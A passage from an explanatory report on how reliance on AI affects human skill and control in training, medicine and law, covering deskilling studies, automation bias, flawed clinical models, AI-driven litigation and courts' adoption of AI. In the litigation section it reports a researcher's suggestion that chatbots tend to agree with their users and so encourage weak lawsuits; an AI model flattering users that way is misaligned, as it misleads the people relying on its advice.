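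Adoption is hard to reverse because it leaves some beginners with less skilled teachers. Suppose, with invented figures, that juniors become as skilled as the lawyer who trains them, and that the best lawyer in a city has a skill of 100 and employs ten juniors. AI then does the work of four of them, who find jobs with a lawyer whose skill is 60 and who previously couldn't attract any juniors. The next generation's average skill is 84 instead of 100, though nobody is unemployed. The four might have been willing to pay to stay with the better lawyer, but they have no savings and can't borrow against skills they don't yet have, so they can offer only their labour, which AI has made less valuable.

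AI can also have the opposite effect. If it saved the best lawyer enough time to run two teams of six, she would train 12 juniors instead of 10, and good practice would spread faster. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, but nobody has tracked where the displaced beginners go.

Beginners who keep their jobs may also learn less from them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a software library they had not used before. The half who had an AI assistant finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference was small enough to be chance. They scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for those who worked without it. Among those with the assistant, people who asked it to explain things learned much more than people who had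 it write the code.

This was one short session with a test straight afterwards, so it can't show what happens over a career, but the result is not unusual. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments repeatedly find that AI can improve people's immediate performance while their unassisted performance stays the same or gets worse, depending on how they interact with it. The paper argues that nobody would know if AI were eroding skills on a large scale, because the companies that track AI use see what people produce with it, not what they could do alone. It doesn't claim that such erosion is happening.

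*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found a related change in hiring, using data on millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses. The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, as the hospital department did, rather than from dismissals.

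AI may not be the cause of the gap. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed higher interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained after they allowed for occupations' exposure to interest rates and for remote work, and that it kept widening long after rates had peaked. But it shrank when they allowed for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap was smaller in national surveys. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says other researchers have found similar effects in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, so any decline that began earlier that year must have had another cause at first.

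Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as an early description, not proof of cause. But the cause matters less for whether adoption can be reversed. Even an employer that hired few beginners because of interest rates will be short of experienced staff in ten years, and may then find it harder to do without AI.

### Employers that went back

Some employers have reversed course without much difficulty. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 it began recruiting people again, after its chief executive conceded that too much emphasis on cost had lowered the quality of service. The same year, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that a new AI voice system had made 45 call-centre jobs unnecessary, then withdrew the cuts within weeks and apologised to the staff. Their union said that calls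 had been increasing and that the bank had been offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

The main harm to Klarna was a period of poorer service, and to the bank it was overtime and embarrassment. Both companies noticed the problem quickly because unhappy customers complain. Both could also find and train the people they needed within weeks, and the bank's staff had not yet left. A hospital that wanted its specialists back after six years would have none of these advantages.

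Reversals like these are also the most likely to become public. A company that rehires its staff may announce it, while an institution that looks into going back and finds it can't has nothing to announce. The two cases are good evidence that firms can undo a recent mistake in work that is quick to learn. They provide little evidence about work that takes years to learn, where firms would have to start going back long before anyone could be sure they needed to.

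## What has happened to clinical judgment in medicine?

Doctors make many serious mistakes without AI. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people in the United States each year, and that fifteen conditions account for more than half of the harm. Software that alerted doctors to those conditions at the right moment could save many lives, so a hospital that refused to try it would need a good reason.

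The best evidence that AI benefits medicine comes from breast screening. In the MASAI trial in Sweden, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read in the standard way, by two radiologists, or with AI support. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do.

Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The difference could be due to chance, but a large increase in interval cancers with AI is unlikely. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, most of the extra cancers were small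 and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women were treated unnecessarily.

### From less reading to fewer readers

The AI saved work by determining how many radiologists read each mammogram. It sorted the images by risk, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk. About 90% of the images went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Halving the reading for 90% of the images cuts the total by 45%, close to the saving measured in the trial. A radiologist still looked at every image, but most women no longer got a second radiologist's opinion.

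A health service can use the time it saves to see patients sooner or to discuss difficult cases. If it instead leaves posts empty because it expects to need fewer readers, it wouldn't have enough radiologists to go back to two readers per image.

The Capital Region of Denmark introduced AI into breast cancer screening in November 2021. Ilse Vejborg, one of the doctors behind the change, explains in the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital* that the region had too few breast radiologists and more older women to screen. A single radiologist now reads the roughly 70% of mammograms with the lowest risk. Vejborg's conference slides (2026) list the AI as the first reader of these images and the radiologist as the second. If they disagree, the image goes to a consensus discussion, where a radiologist always decides.

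After the Danish screening programme introduced AI, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings, the false-positive rate fell from 2.4% to 1.6%, and radiologists had about a third less reading to do. These figures compare women screened before and after the introduction, so other changes may have contributed.

*Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage* (Rough, 2026) reports that BreastScreen NSW, the public screening service in the Australian state of New South Wales, will use software instead of one of the two initial radiologists to read every woman's first screening mammogram. During a staged introduction, the service called back 20% fewer women for further tests.

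A shortage of radiologists makes adopting AI more reasonable, because without it patients may face a long wait rather than get a second radiologist. The shortage also makes the change harder to reverse, because a service that never filled its posts has no dismissed radiologists to try to rehire.

The new arrangement also depends on experienced radiologists. *Early indicators of the impact of using AI in mammography screening* reports that in the first year of the Danish programme, the single readers were all senior full-time breast radiologists, 19 in total. Until then, two radiologists had read every image, so a less experienced reader could learn when a colleague spotted something she had missed. If most images go to a single senior reader, the programme needs another way to train future senior readers.

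But the need for radiologists may fall by much less than 44%. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, counted radiologists' working time at all 16 breast centres in Norway. Reading screening mammograms took 6.5 of about 71 person-years, or 9%. Most of the rest went to examining women with symptoms and following up suspicious screening results. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save 3.3 person-years, less than 5% of the total. The hypothetical hospital department described earlier could manage with 44% fewer specialists only if its specialists did almost nothing but read screening images.

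The saving could also disappear. Norway's programme calls back 3.2% of women for further tests, each taking about an hour of a radiologist's time. Hovda and colleagues calculate that if AI raised the recall rate to 5.5%, the extra tests would take 4.6 person-years, more than the AI saved.

Some managers want to go further and stop radiologists from reading most images. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospital system, said the system could already replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI" if regulators allowed it. Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI* describes an arrangement in which a radiologist would see a mammogram only if the AI flagged it as abnormal. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that this would immediately harm and kill patients.

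MASAI does not settle their dispute, because a radiologist read every image in that trial. AI already works alone on at least one narrower task. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients, a system that looks for eye disease caught 87% of cases and correctly cleared 91% of those without it, with no specialist checking its results. Whether that accuracy would be good enough for breast cancer depends on what happens to the patients the system misses and whether they would otherwise have seen a specialist.

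The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that AI would soon replace radiologists, but their number in the United States has grown since then, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). Eadicicco's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026) cites an official projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% across all occupations. Radiology has adopted far more AI than other specialties, and accounts for 1,041 of the 1,357 AI medical devices that American regulators have approved. Heavy use of AI has therefore not yet reduced the number of radiologists who could take over from it, but a hospital would also need to know how well they work without it.

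### Do doctors get worse without the AI?

Researchers have measured AI's effect on clinical judgment most directly in colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera. She looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The usual measure of her skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. AI systems help by drawing a box around suspicious spots on the screen.

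Hospitals have good reasons to use these systems. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7% across 44 randomised trials. Each additional percentage point in an endoscopist's rate is associated with about a 3% lower risk of cancer for patients. However, most of the extra adenomas that AI helps to find are tiny and unlikely to become dangerous. No randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy prevents cancers or deaths, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*.

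*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI at the end of 2021. After the introduction, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether AI was used. The adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), although all 19 endoscopists were very experienced.

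In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. The endoscopists worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Their performance did not differ significantly between the two phases without AI.

The studies differ in their results and in other ways. In this table, an odds ratio below 1 means that the endoscopists found growths less often after they had used AI.

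| | Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | Pedersen and colleagues, Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| When they worked without AI | On some days, while using it on others | After the AI was gone |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma or cancer of any size | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Rate before AI | 28.4% | Experienced 28.3%, inexperienced 31.9% |
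| Rate without AI afterwards | 22.4% | Experienced 27.2%, inexperienced 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), inexperienced 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The fall in Poland is large, but AI may not have caused it. On 1 January 2022, soon after the AI arrived, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme. This gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The endoscopists may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long each examination took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important omission and suspects that differences between the two groups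 of patients remained after the adjustment.

The results with AI in the second period suggest another cause. Endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. A change in the patients or the pace of work would lower the rates both with and without AI. Deskilling could too, if the endoscopists had stopped looking carefully and the AI made up for only part of the loss.

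If the fall was real, lost skill is an unlikely explanation. The endoscopists averaged nearly 28 years' experience. In the second period, excluding a short settling-in period, they each performed about 39 colonoscopies with AI and 34 without it on average, so they had plenty of practice at working alone. Budzyń and colleagues also argue that the skills of such experienced endoscopists would hardly change over a few months, though they use this argument to rule out other causes of the decline. They suggest that the endoscopists became less motivated and focused when they worked without AI. An earlier experiment fits this explanation, since endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was also being used to detect polyps.

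Such a lapse might pass once people know that the AI is gone for good. Pedersen and colleagues suggest this as one reason they found no loss in Norway, where the experienced endoscopists had each done an average of about 180 colonoscopies with AI before they stopped using it. If so, the recovery would help an institution that plans its return to unassisted work more than one whose system fails without warning.

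The Norwegian study does not rule out a moderate lasting loss. Before they used AI, the experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients. An odds ratio of 0.76, the lower end of the interval, would mean a rate of about 23%. The data therefore fit a loss of five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in Poland, but they also fit a small improvement. The two studies' intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so a loss in that range would fit both.

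The Norwegian study counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so it would also miss a decline in endoscopists' ability to find smaller ones. In the Polish study, the detection rate fell, but the average number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per patient). Perhaps endoscopists who have used AI miss small growths but still find the important ones, though advanced adenomas were too rare in the study for anyone to be sure.

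The inexperienced endoscopists began the last phase more than a year after the first, on average, and would normally have improved with practice in that time. That improvement could have hidden any slowdown in learning caused by AI. Some of them also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and one did only 14. Neither study had a comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, which would have shown how detection rates changed over the same months without it.

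Another Polish study suggests that beginners can learn better with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In the first 1,000 colonoscopies each did alone and without AI, those trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also seemed to spend longer on each examination, perhaps because the AI's frequent alerts had taught them to look carefully. The result is evidence against never-skilling, at least for tasks in which the AI points at something and the trainee can look for herself. But with three people in each group, the difference may come from the individuals rather than their training.

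Colonoscopy also provides an example of a hospital that stopped using AI without difficulty. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried a detection system for three months, found that it made no significant difference, and didn't keep it. When a unit gives up a system this early, it hasn't lost any staff, and its doctors have lost little practice in working without the system.

Together, these studies make a temporary loss of attention plausible, but they don't prove a lasting loss of skill. The longest covered less than four years, a small part of a medical career. The studies also tested people who had learned the work before AI arrived or had recently trained under those who had.

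### When the AI is wrong

How well a doctor performs without AI also matters when she is using it, because she has to notice its mistakes. Several of the experiments Sánchez reviews tested this by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice.

In one experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists did better when the suggestion was wrong, but their share of correct ratings still fell from 82% to 46%.

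The experiment is good evidence that automation bias affects experts. It can't be used to estimate how often that bias harms patients, because real systems make far fewer mistakes than this invented one and nobody's health depended on the answers.

AI can also mislead radiologists by failing to mark a cancer. In another experiment, ten radiologists from Britain's breast-screening service read 60 examinations, with and without AI. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the typical reader found them 39% of the time when reading with the AI and 71% of the time when reading without it. These percentages correspond to *d* in the clinic example, the share of the AI's errors that a person catches. The study was small and had an unusually high number of errors, but it is directly relevant to single reading, where one radiologist is the only person who can catch what the AI has missed.

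MASAI suggests why a screening programme might accept such a loss. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of the cancers in the trial, compared with 73.8% under standard reading. They may have become worse at noticing what the AI missed, but the AI more than made up for it by finding cancers they would have missed. Because the programme found a larger share of the cancers overall, it would have little reason to notice the decline in *d*.

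Training may not stop physicians from being misled by wrong AI advice. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with a language model's advice available. For half of them, the researchers had put serious errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others, even though they were free to ignore the advice. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

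Explanations from the AI are not a reliable safeguard either. A system usually produces them after making its prediction, and they may not reflect how it reached the result. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can increase a doctor's trust without helping her tell right advice from wrong.

However, wrong advice from people can mislead doctors too. When researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert, the physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Medicine has always had to cope with confident colleagues who are wrong, but a faulty AI system can mislead doctors in hundreds of hospitals at once.

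The kind of task probably matters as well. Sánchez suggests that AI helped in screening and colonoscopy but not in the GPT-4 trial because a marked spot is easier to check than a whole diagnosis. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

### Failures that no single doctor can see

The Epic Sepsis Model was supposed to warn staff when a hospital patient was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it performed poorly. It gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who didn't only 63% of the time. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

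The researchers found that the model identified 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. It also flagged 17% of patients who did not have sepsis. These figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The model would have flagged 22 of them and missed 44, while raising about 160 false alarms.

A doctor would soon learn that most of the model's alerts were false. She would find it much harder to discover that it missed two cases in three, because she saw her patients one at a time and nobody showed her the total. Even excellent unassisted judgment at the bedside would not have revealed how bad the model was. Hospitals could learn that only by comparing its warnings with what happened to thousands of patients.

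A clinic can arguably lose control of individual decisions and still control the quality of its care, but only if the results are checked. The case of the sepsis model shows that institutions may not do this checking, and that outsiders can do it for them if they have an independent way to establish which patients were ill.

Even a model that does exactly what its designers asked can fail unnoticed. Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial program that helped decide which patients should get extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. In a simulation, the researchers replaced cost with a direct measure of illness, and the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help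 rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A nurse who used the program could not have seen the problem in any one patient's score, because it came from the designers' earlier decision to predict cost.

Most trials of medical AI test whether it helps. Few are large enough to detect rare or gradual harm, so it is only mildly reassuring that there is little strong evidence of harm. MASAI is an exception because it followed women long enough to count the cancers that screening had missed.

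### Pressure from insurers and courts

So far, hospitals have mostly chosen AI for its benefits or because they lacked staff. The institutions that pay and judge hospitals could also push them to use it, even where a doctor would rather decide alone.

Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for a treatment. A hospital employee needs an hour to write an appeal, which costs the hospital $60, and half of all appeals succeed, so the hospital contests only refusals worth more than $120. If AI can write an equally good appeal for $2, that threshold falls to $4. The insurer then receives many more appeals and has a good reason to have AI read them. If it also uses AI to examine the original claims, refusing them becomes cheaper too.

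Neither hospitals nor insurers can easily be the first to stop using AI for appeals. A hospital that went back to writing appeals by hand would lose money, and an insurer that read every appeal by hand would need a much larger staff. A doctor employed by the insurer might still sign each refusal, which would keep her formal authority over what counts as necessary treatment. But if she had only a few seconds for each case, she would have little control over the decision. A rule requiring a doctor's signature would not change this unless it also gave her enough time to read the patient's record.

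Malpractice law could have a stronger effect on doctors themselves. A doctor is negligent if her care falls below the customary standard of her profession. Sánchez observes that using AI is not yet customary, so failing to use it is not yet negligent. In the meantime, a patient can sue a doctor for misdiagnosis if she follows a wrong AI recommendation, or accuse her of ignoring available information if she rejects a correct one.

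*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) argues that once AI is clearly better than doctors at diagnosis, malpractice law will make its use the standard of care. At first, doctors and AI together might do better than either alone, because they make different mistakes. But as the AI improved, a doctor who overruled it would take a growing legal risk, since her patient's lawyer could point to its better record. She would be safer accepting every recommendation, and her hospital might eventually question whether to keep paying her to do so.

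No one in this account wants doctors to lose their judgment. The law exists to protect patients from inferior care, and each verdict might be fair to the patient who brought the case. Froomkin and colleagues worried that the result could still be worse medicine, because doctors would no longer be able to check the diagnoses from which future systems learn. They proposed changing the standard of care to require doctors to take a meaningful part in diagnosis.

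The argument depends on AI being demonstrably better in ordinary practice, not just in a trial. MASAI comes close to showing this for AI that works with a radiologist, but not for AI that replaces one. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation on AI for colonoscopy in its 2025 guideline because it was too uncertain about the long-term benefits. A patient would find it hard to argue that a doctor broke a professional standard by working without a system that the profession has not recommended.

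NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has nevertheless received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to a September 2026 opinion article by Daniel Sokol that Sánchez cites. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation, and to give a reason other than that the AI made it. The doctor in the clinic example could no longer give such a reason for the drafts she signs.

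## What has happened to judgment in courts and law firms?

Judges usually have to explain their decisions in writing, under their own names, and the losing side can ask a higher court to review the explanation. Courts also face little competition. These protections make law a hard test of the argument. If judges lose effective control anyway, people in less protected institutions probably will too, such as doctors, who can sign a prescription without explaining it. If judges keep control, that may only show that the protections work, and clinics without them could still lose it.

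The protections also make a loss of control harder to notice. The judge would keep her legal authority to decide even if she could no longer tell a good draft from a bad one. Written reasons used to be fair evidence that somebody had thought about the case, but a language model can now produce them in seconds.

Pressure on courts to use AI would have to come mainly from their workload. If AI makes lawsuits cheaper to file, courts will receive more of them and may adopt AI to cope. Lawyers and courts can then each cite the other's use of AI to justify their own.

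### Cheaper lawsuits

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases in American federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. Between the fiscal years 2005 and 2022, about 11% of cases, or an average of about 23,000 a year, involved somebody representing themselves ("pro se"). By 2025 this had risen to 16.8%, or 41,490 cases. *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) reports 29,323 for 2026 up to May.

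The pattern of the increase fits AI use well. The increase came from plaintiffs, who choose to go to court, rather than defendants. It was steep in disputes where writing the complaint is much of the work, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and almost absent in patent cases. Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints through software that detects AI-generated text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, and 18% of those from early 2026. Lawyers wrote many of the complaints in this sample, so the results don't show how many self-represented people used AI.

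Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar pattern in about 2.8 million filings. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by about 3 points a year afterwards.

Neither study can prove that AI caused the increase, because everybody gained access to ChatGPT at once and there is no comparison group. Debt and politics probably contributed, but they don't explain the increase well without AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points to rising household debt, and to federal agencies that stopped bringing cases on behalf of ordinary people in 2025, the year of the largest jump. It also notes that self-represented filings rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, a period that included a recession and predated ChatGPT. But the 2025 figure is 79% above the earlier average. If poverty were the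 main cause, we would also expect a larger share of plaintiffs to ask the court to waive its filing fee. According to *The New Pro Se*, the share of self-represented cases with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

More lawsuits can be a good thing. Without AI, Nan Zhong, a software manager, might never have reached a court. He believed that four universities had rejected his son because of his race, and he approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations but couldn't find an attorney to take the case. He and his son wrote their complaints with AI, and have since partly defeated an attempt to have one of the suits thrown out, as Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports.

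Before ChatGPT, self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Shah and Levy found that outcomes have changed little since then. Among cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed 63%, up from 60%, and 23% settled, up from 20%. But because there were so many more cases, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Several hundred more people each quarter are getting something from a court case, even though the average case is no stronger.

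Cohen-Sasson found that judges dismissed 61.1% of complaints that looked AI-written, compared with 53.6% of the rest, even though the AI-style complaints cited more law. He suggests that the effort of drafting a complaint used to discourage weak claims. He also suggests that a lawyer would have advised against some of these cases, while a chatbot tends to agree with its user. Inexperience could also explain part of the difference, since more of the plaintiffs with AI-style complaints had no earlier case in the sample.

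The courts have more to read as a result. The average number of entries in the court's record during the first 180 days of a self-represented case rose from 16.9 to 23.3 by mid-2025. Entries also increased in cases with lawyers on both sides. Yet cases took no longer to finish, and the number of judges barely changed. Judges and their staff may be working harder or spending less time on each document. If they are reading less closely, judges could be losing some effective control because of other people's use of AI, even before they use it themselves.

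### Courts that adopt AI to keep up

Brazil's courts have far too many cases. *Morosidade é desafio para o Judiciário* (Campos, 2026) reports that new cases rose by 61% in 16 years while the number of judges rose by 18%. Each judge therefore now receives about 36% more new cases. CNJ's *The Justice 4.0 Program* (2025) counts nine judges per 100,000 people, half the European figure. Generative AI didn't create this overload, since most of the growth happened before it.

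Many Brazilian courts have turned to AI. A survey by the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees most of Brazil's judiciary, found 157 AI projects in 43 courts, more than four-fifths of them begun in 2024 or 2025 (CNJ, *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional*, 2025). Justen's *Uso de IA pelos Tribunais e Juízes Brasileiros* (2026) considers it reasonable to assume that the courts did this at least partly to cope with their caseloads.

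Pierri, Fontenele and Nunes (2026), in *AI and Judicial Productivity*, studied one of these tools in the city of Fortaleza. After a judge there issues a ruling, a clerk prepares the document that puts it into effect, such as a summons. The tool groups similar rulings, so a clerk can do a single analysis for ten rulings and prepare all ten documents together. In a trial with 62 clerks, those with the tool produced about ten more documents a day than those without it, or 37% more. The average time per document fell from about 16 minutes to 12. The researchers randomly assigned the rulings but not the clerks, so the group with the tool may have included faster workers.

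This is a good use of AI by most standards. The tool doesn't influence the ruling, and a court that lost it could train clerks to go back to handling documents one at a time, though this would take a third more of their time. But because clerks finish each document faster with the tool, cases return to the judge sooner. Pierri and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may just move the bottleneck, and if it moves to the judge, she will have a stronger reason to want help with the rulings.

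In Brazil, about 80% of more than 1,800 legal professionals surveyed in 2026 used generative AI often, up from 55% a year earlier, according to AcademicJobs' *A Revolução da IA Generativa no Setor Jurídico Brasileiro*. *The AI Arms Race in the Courts*, from the legal directory Chambers, illustrates how software turns an airline passenger's ticket data into a lawsuit within minutes and how defendants automate their responses, but it doesn't measure how many claims start this way.

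Researchers already use each side's adoption to justify the other's. Pierri and colleagues, citing Shah and Levy, argue that courts need to become more productive partly because AI may be increasing litigation. Shah and Levy suggest letting judges use AI to process more cases, or creating a lower court that would sort the simplest ones mostly with AI. Sherman reports in *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management* that members of a new group in the United States, the Judicial AI Consortium, have urged courts to adapt their case management to the influx of cases. These are sensible responses to a real problem, and they all lead to more use of AI.

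But there is no sign yet of a runaway spiral. *Justiça em Números 2025* (CNJ, 2025) reports that Brazil's backlog fell by 3.5 million cases in 2024, to 80.6 million, the largest fall on record. Most of the AI projects were too new to have contributed much, so courts can evidently reduce a huge backlog by other means. If AI helps them reduce it further, millions of people will get a decision sooner.

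### What judges use AI for

More than 60% of American federal judges who answered a survey in late 2025 had used generative AI in their judicial work, according to LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). Of the 502 randomly chosen judges approached, 112 replied, so the margin of error is about nine points. The error could be larger if judges interested in AI were more likely to reply. Only 22.4% used it weekly or daily, and more than a third had never used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). The most common use was legal research.

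*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley and Linna, 2026) also found that judges who used AI in their private lives were more likely to use it at work. This suggests that both familiarity and workload drive adoption, which weakens the case that American judges are adopting AI because of a flood of lawsuits. Judges also disagree about whether to allow AI in their chambers. A third permit or encourage it, 20% forbid it and nearly 18% discourage it, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*.

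Shah and Levy write that federal guidance prohibits judges from drafting opinions with AI. The interim guidance that the courts' administrative office issued in July 2025 is less strict. It lets judges experiment with AI but cautions them against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases. Brazil has gone further, with binding rules that classify AI systems by risk and emphasise human oversight (Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice). Even so, Brazilian courts told the National Council of Justice that they lacked formal policies on judges' and staff members' personal use of AI and worried about depending on private suppliers (CNJ, 2025).

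Whether drafting with AI weakens a judge's control depends a lot on whether she decides the case before reading the draft. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the American survey, sometimes asks AI to draft a ruling after he has decided the case, so he can compare the draft with his own conclusion. A judge who reads the draft first has no conclusion of her own to compare it with, and may find it persuasive because it is well written.

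In 2025, two federal judges issued rulings that contained serious errors, including made-up quotations. Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew his opinion in a securities case, and Henry Wingate in Mississippi replaced an order that had blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools. In letters to the Senate, the judges said that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in the other. Both drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

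The judges kept their formal authority, since the orders were legally theirs, but they did not effectively control the text. Lawyers pointed out the errors within days in Mississippi and after about three weeks in New Jersey, and both judges then tightened their procedures. The episode is good evidence that a judge's name on an order doesn't prove the judge has checked it, and that opposing lawyers can catch errors the judge missed. Two orders are far too few to show how often judges issue orders they haven't checked.

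### Invented citations

Lawyers and litigants make the same kind of mistake much more often. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of cases in which a party relied on material that AI had invented, usually a citation to a case that doesn't exist. The database contained 129 cases in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 1,600 in June 2026, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The legal software company Vaquill reported that it had reached 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

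These numbers don't measure how often AI-assisted filings contain invented citations. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. If courts notice half of all such filings, there have been about 4,400; if they notice one in 20, about 44,000. To calculate a rate, we would also need to know how many filings people wrote with AI, which courts don't record. The database's rapid growth could come from more mistakes, more alert judges or more volunteers sending Charlotin examples.

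Specialised legal research tools make mistakes too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33%. Suppose a lawyer uses a tool that is wrong 17% of the time, each error that gets through costs her $1,000, and she can check a citation for $10 and catch any error. Each check prevents an average loss of $170, so she should check everything under the same inequality that can justify abandoning review. Most lawyers who submit fake cases have therefore been careless or believed that the tool was far more reliable than it was, rather than made a reasonable decision to delegate.

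Invented citations are therefore weaker evidence that control is moving away from human judgment than readers of the headlines might think. They are embarrassing because they are easy to catch. A real case that doesn't quite support the lawyer's point is a better test, because the reader has to understand the case to see the problem. No database records how often lawyers cite cases this way.

Some of the harm falls on other people. Linda Kevins, a judge in New York, complained in January 2026 that such blunders waste the time and money of the court and the opposing side. Many courts have responded in the usual way, by fining the lawyers responsible, and Florida is changing its rules so that filings must verify that the authorities they cite exist.

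### When AI proposes the decision

Private arbitration has moved closer to delegating the decision itself to AI. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organisation that administers disputes outside the courts, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties agree to settle on documents alone. The system summarises each side's claims and lets the parties correct the summary. It then assesses the evidence and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and signs it.

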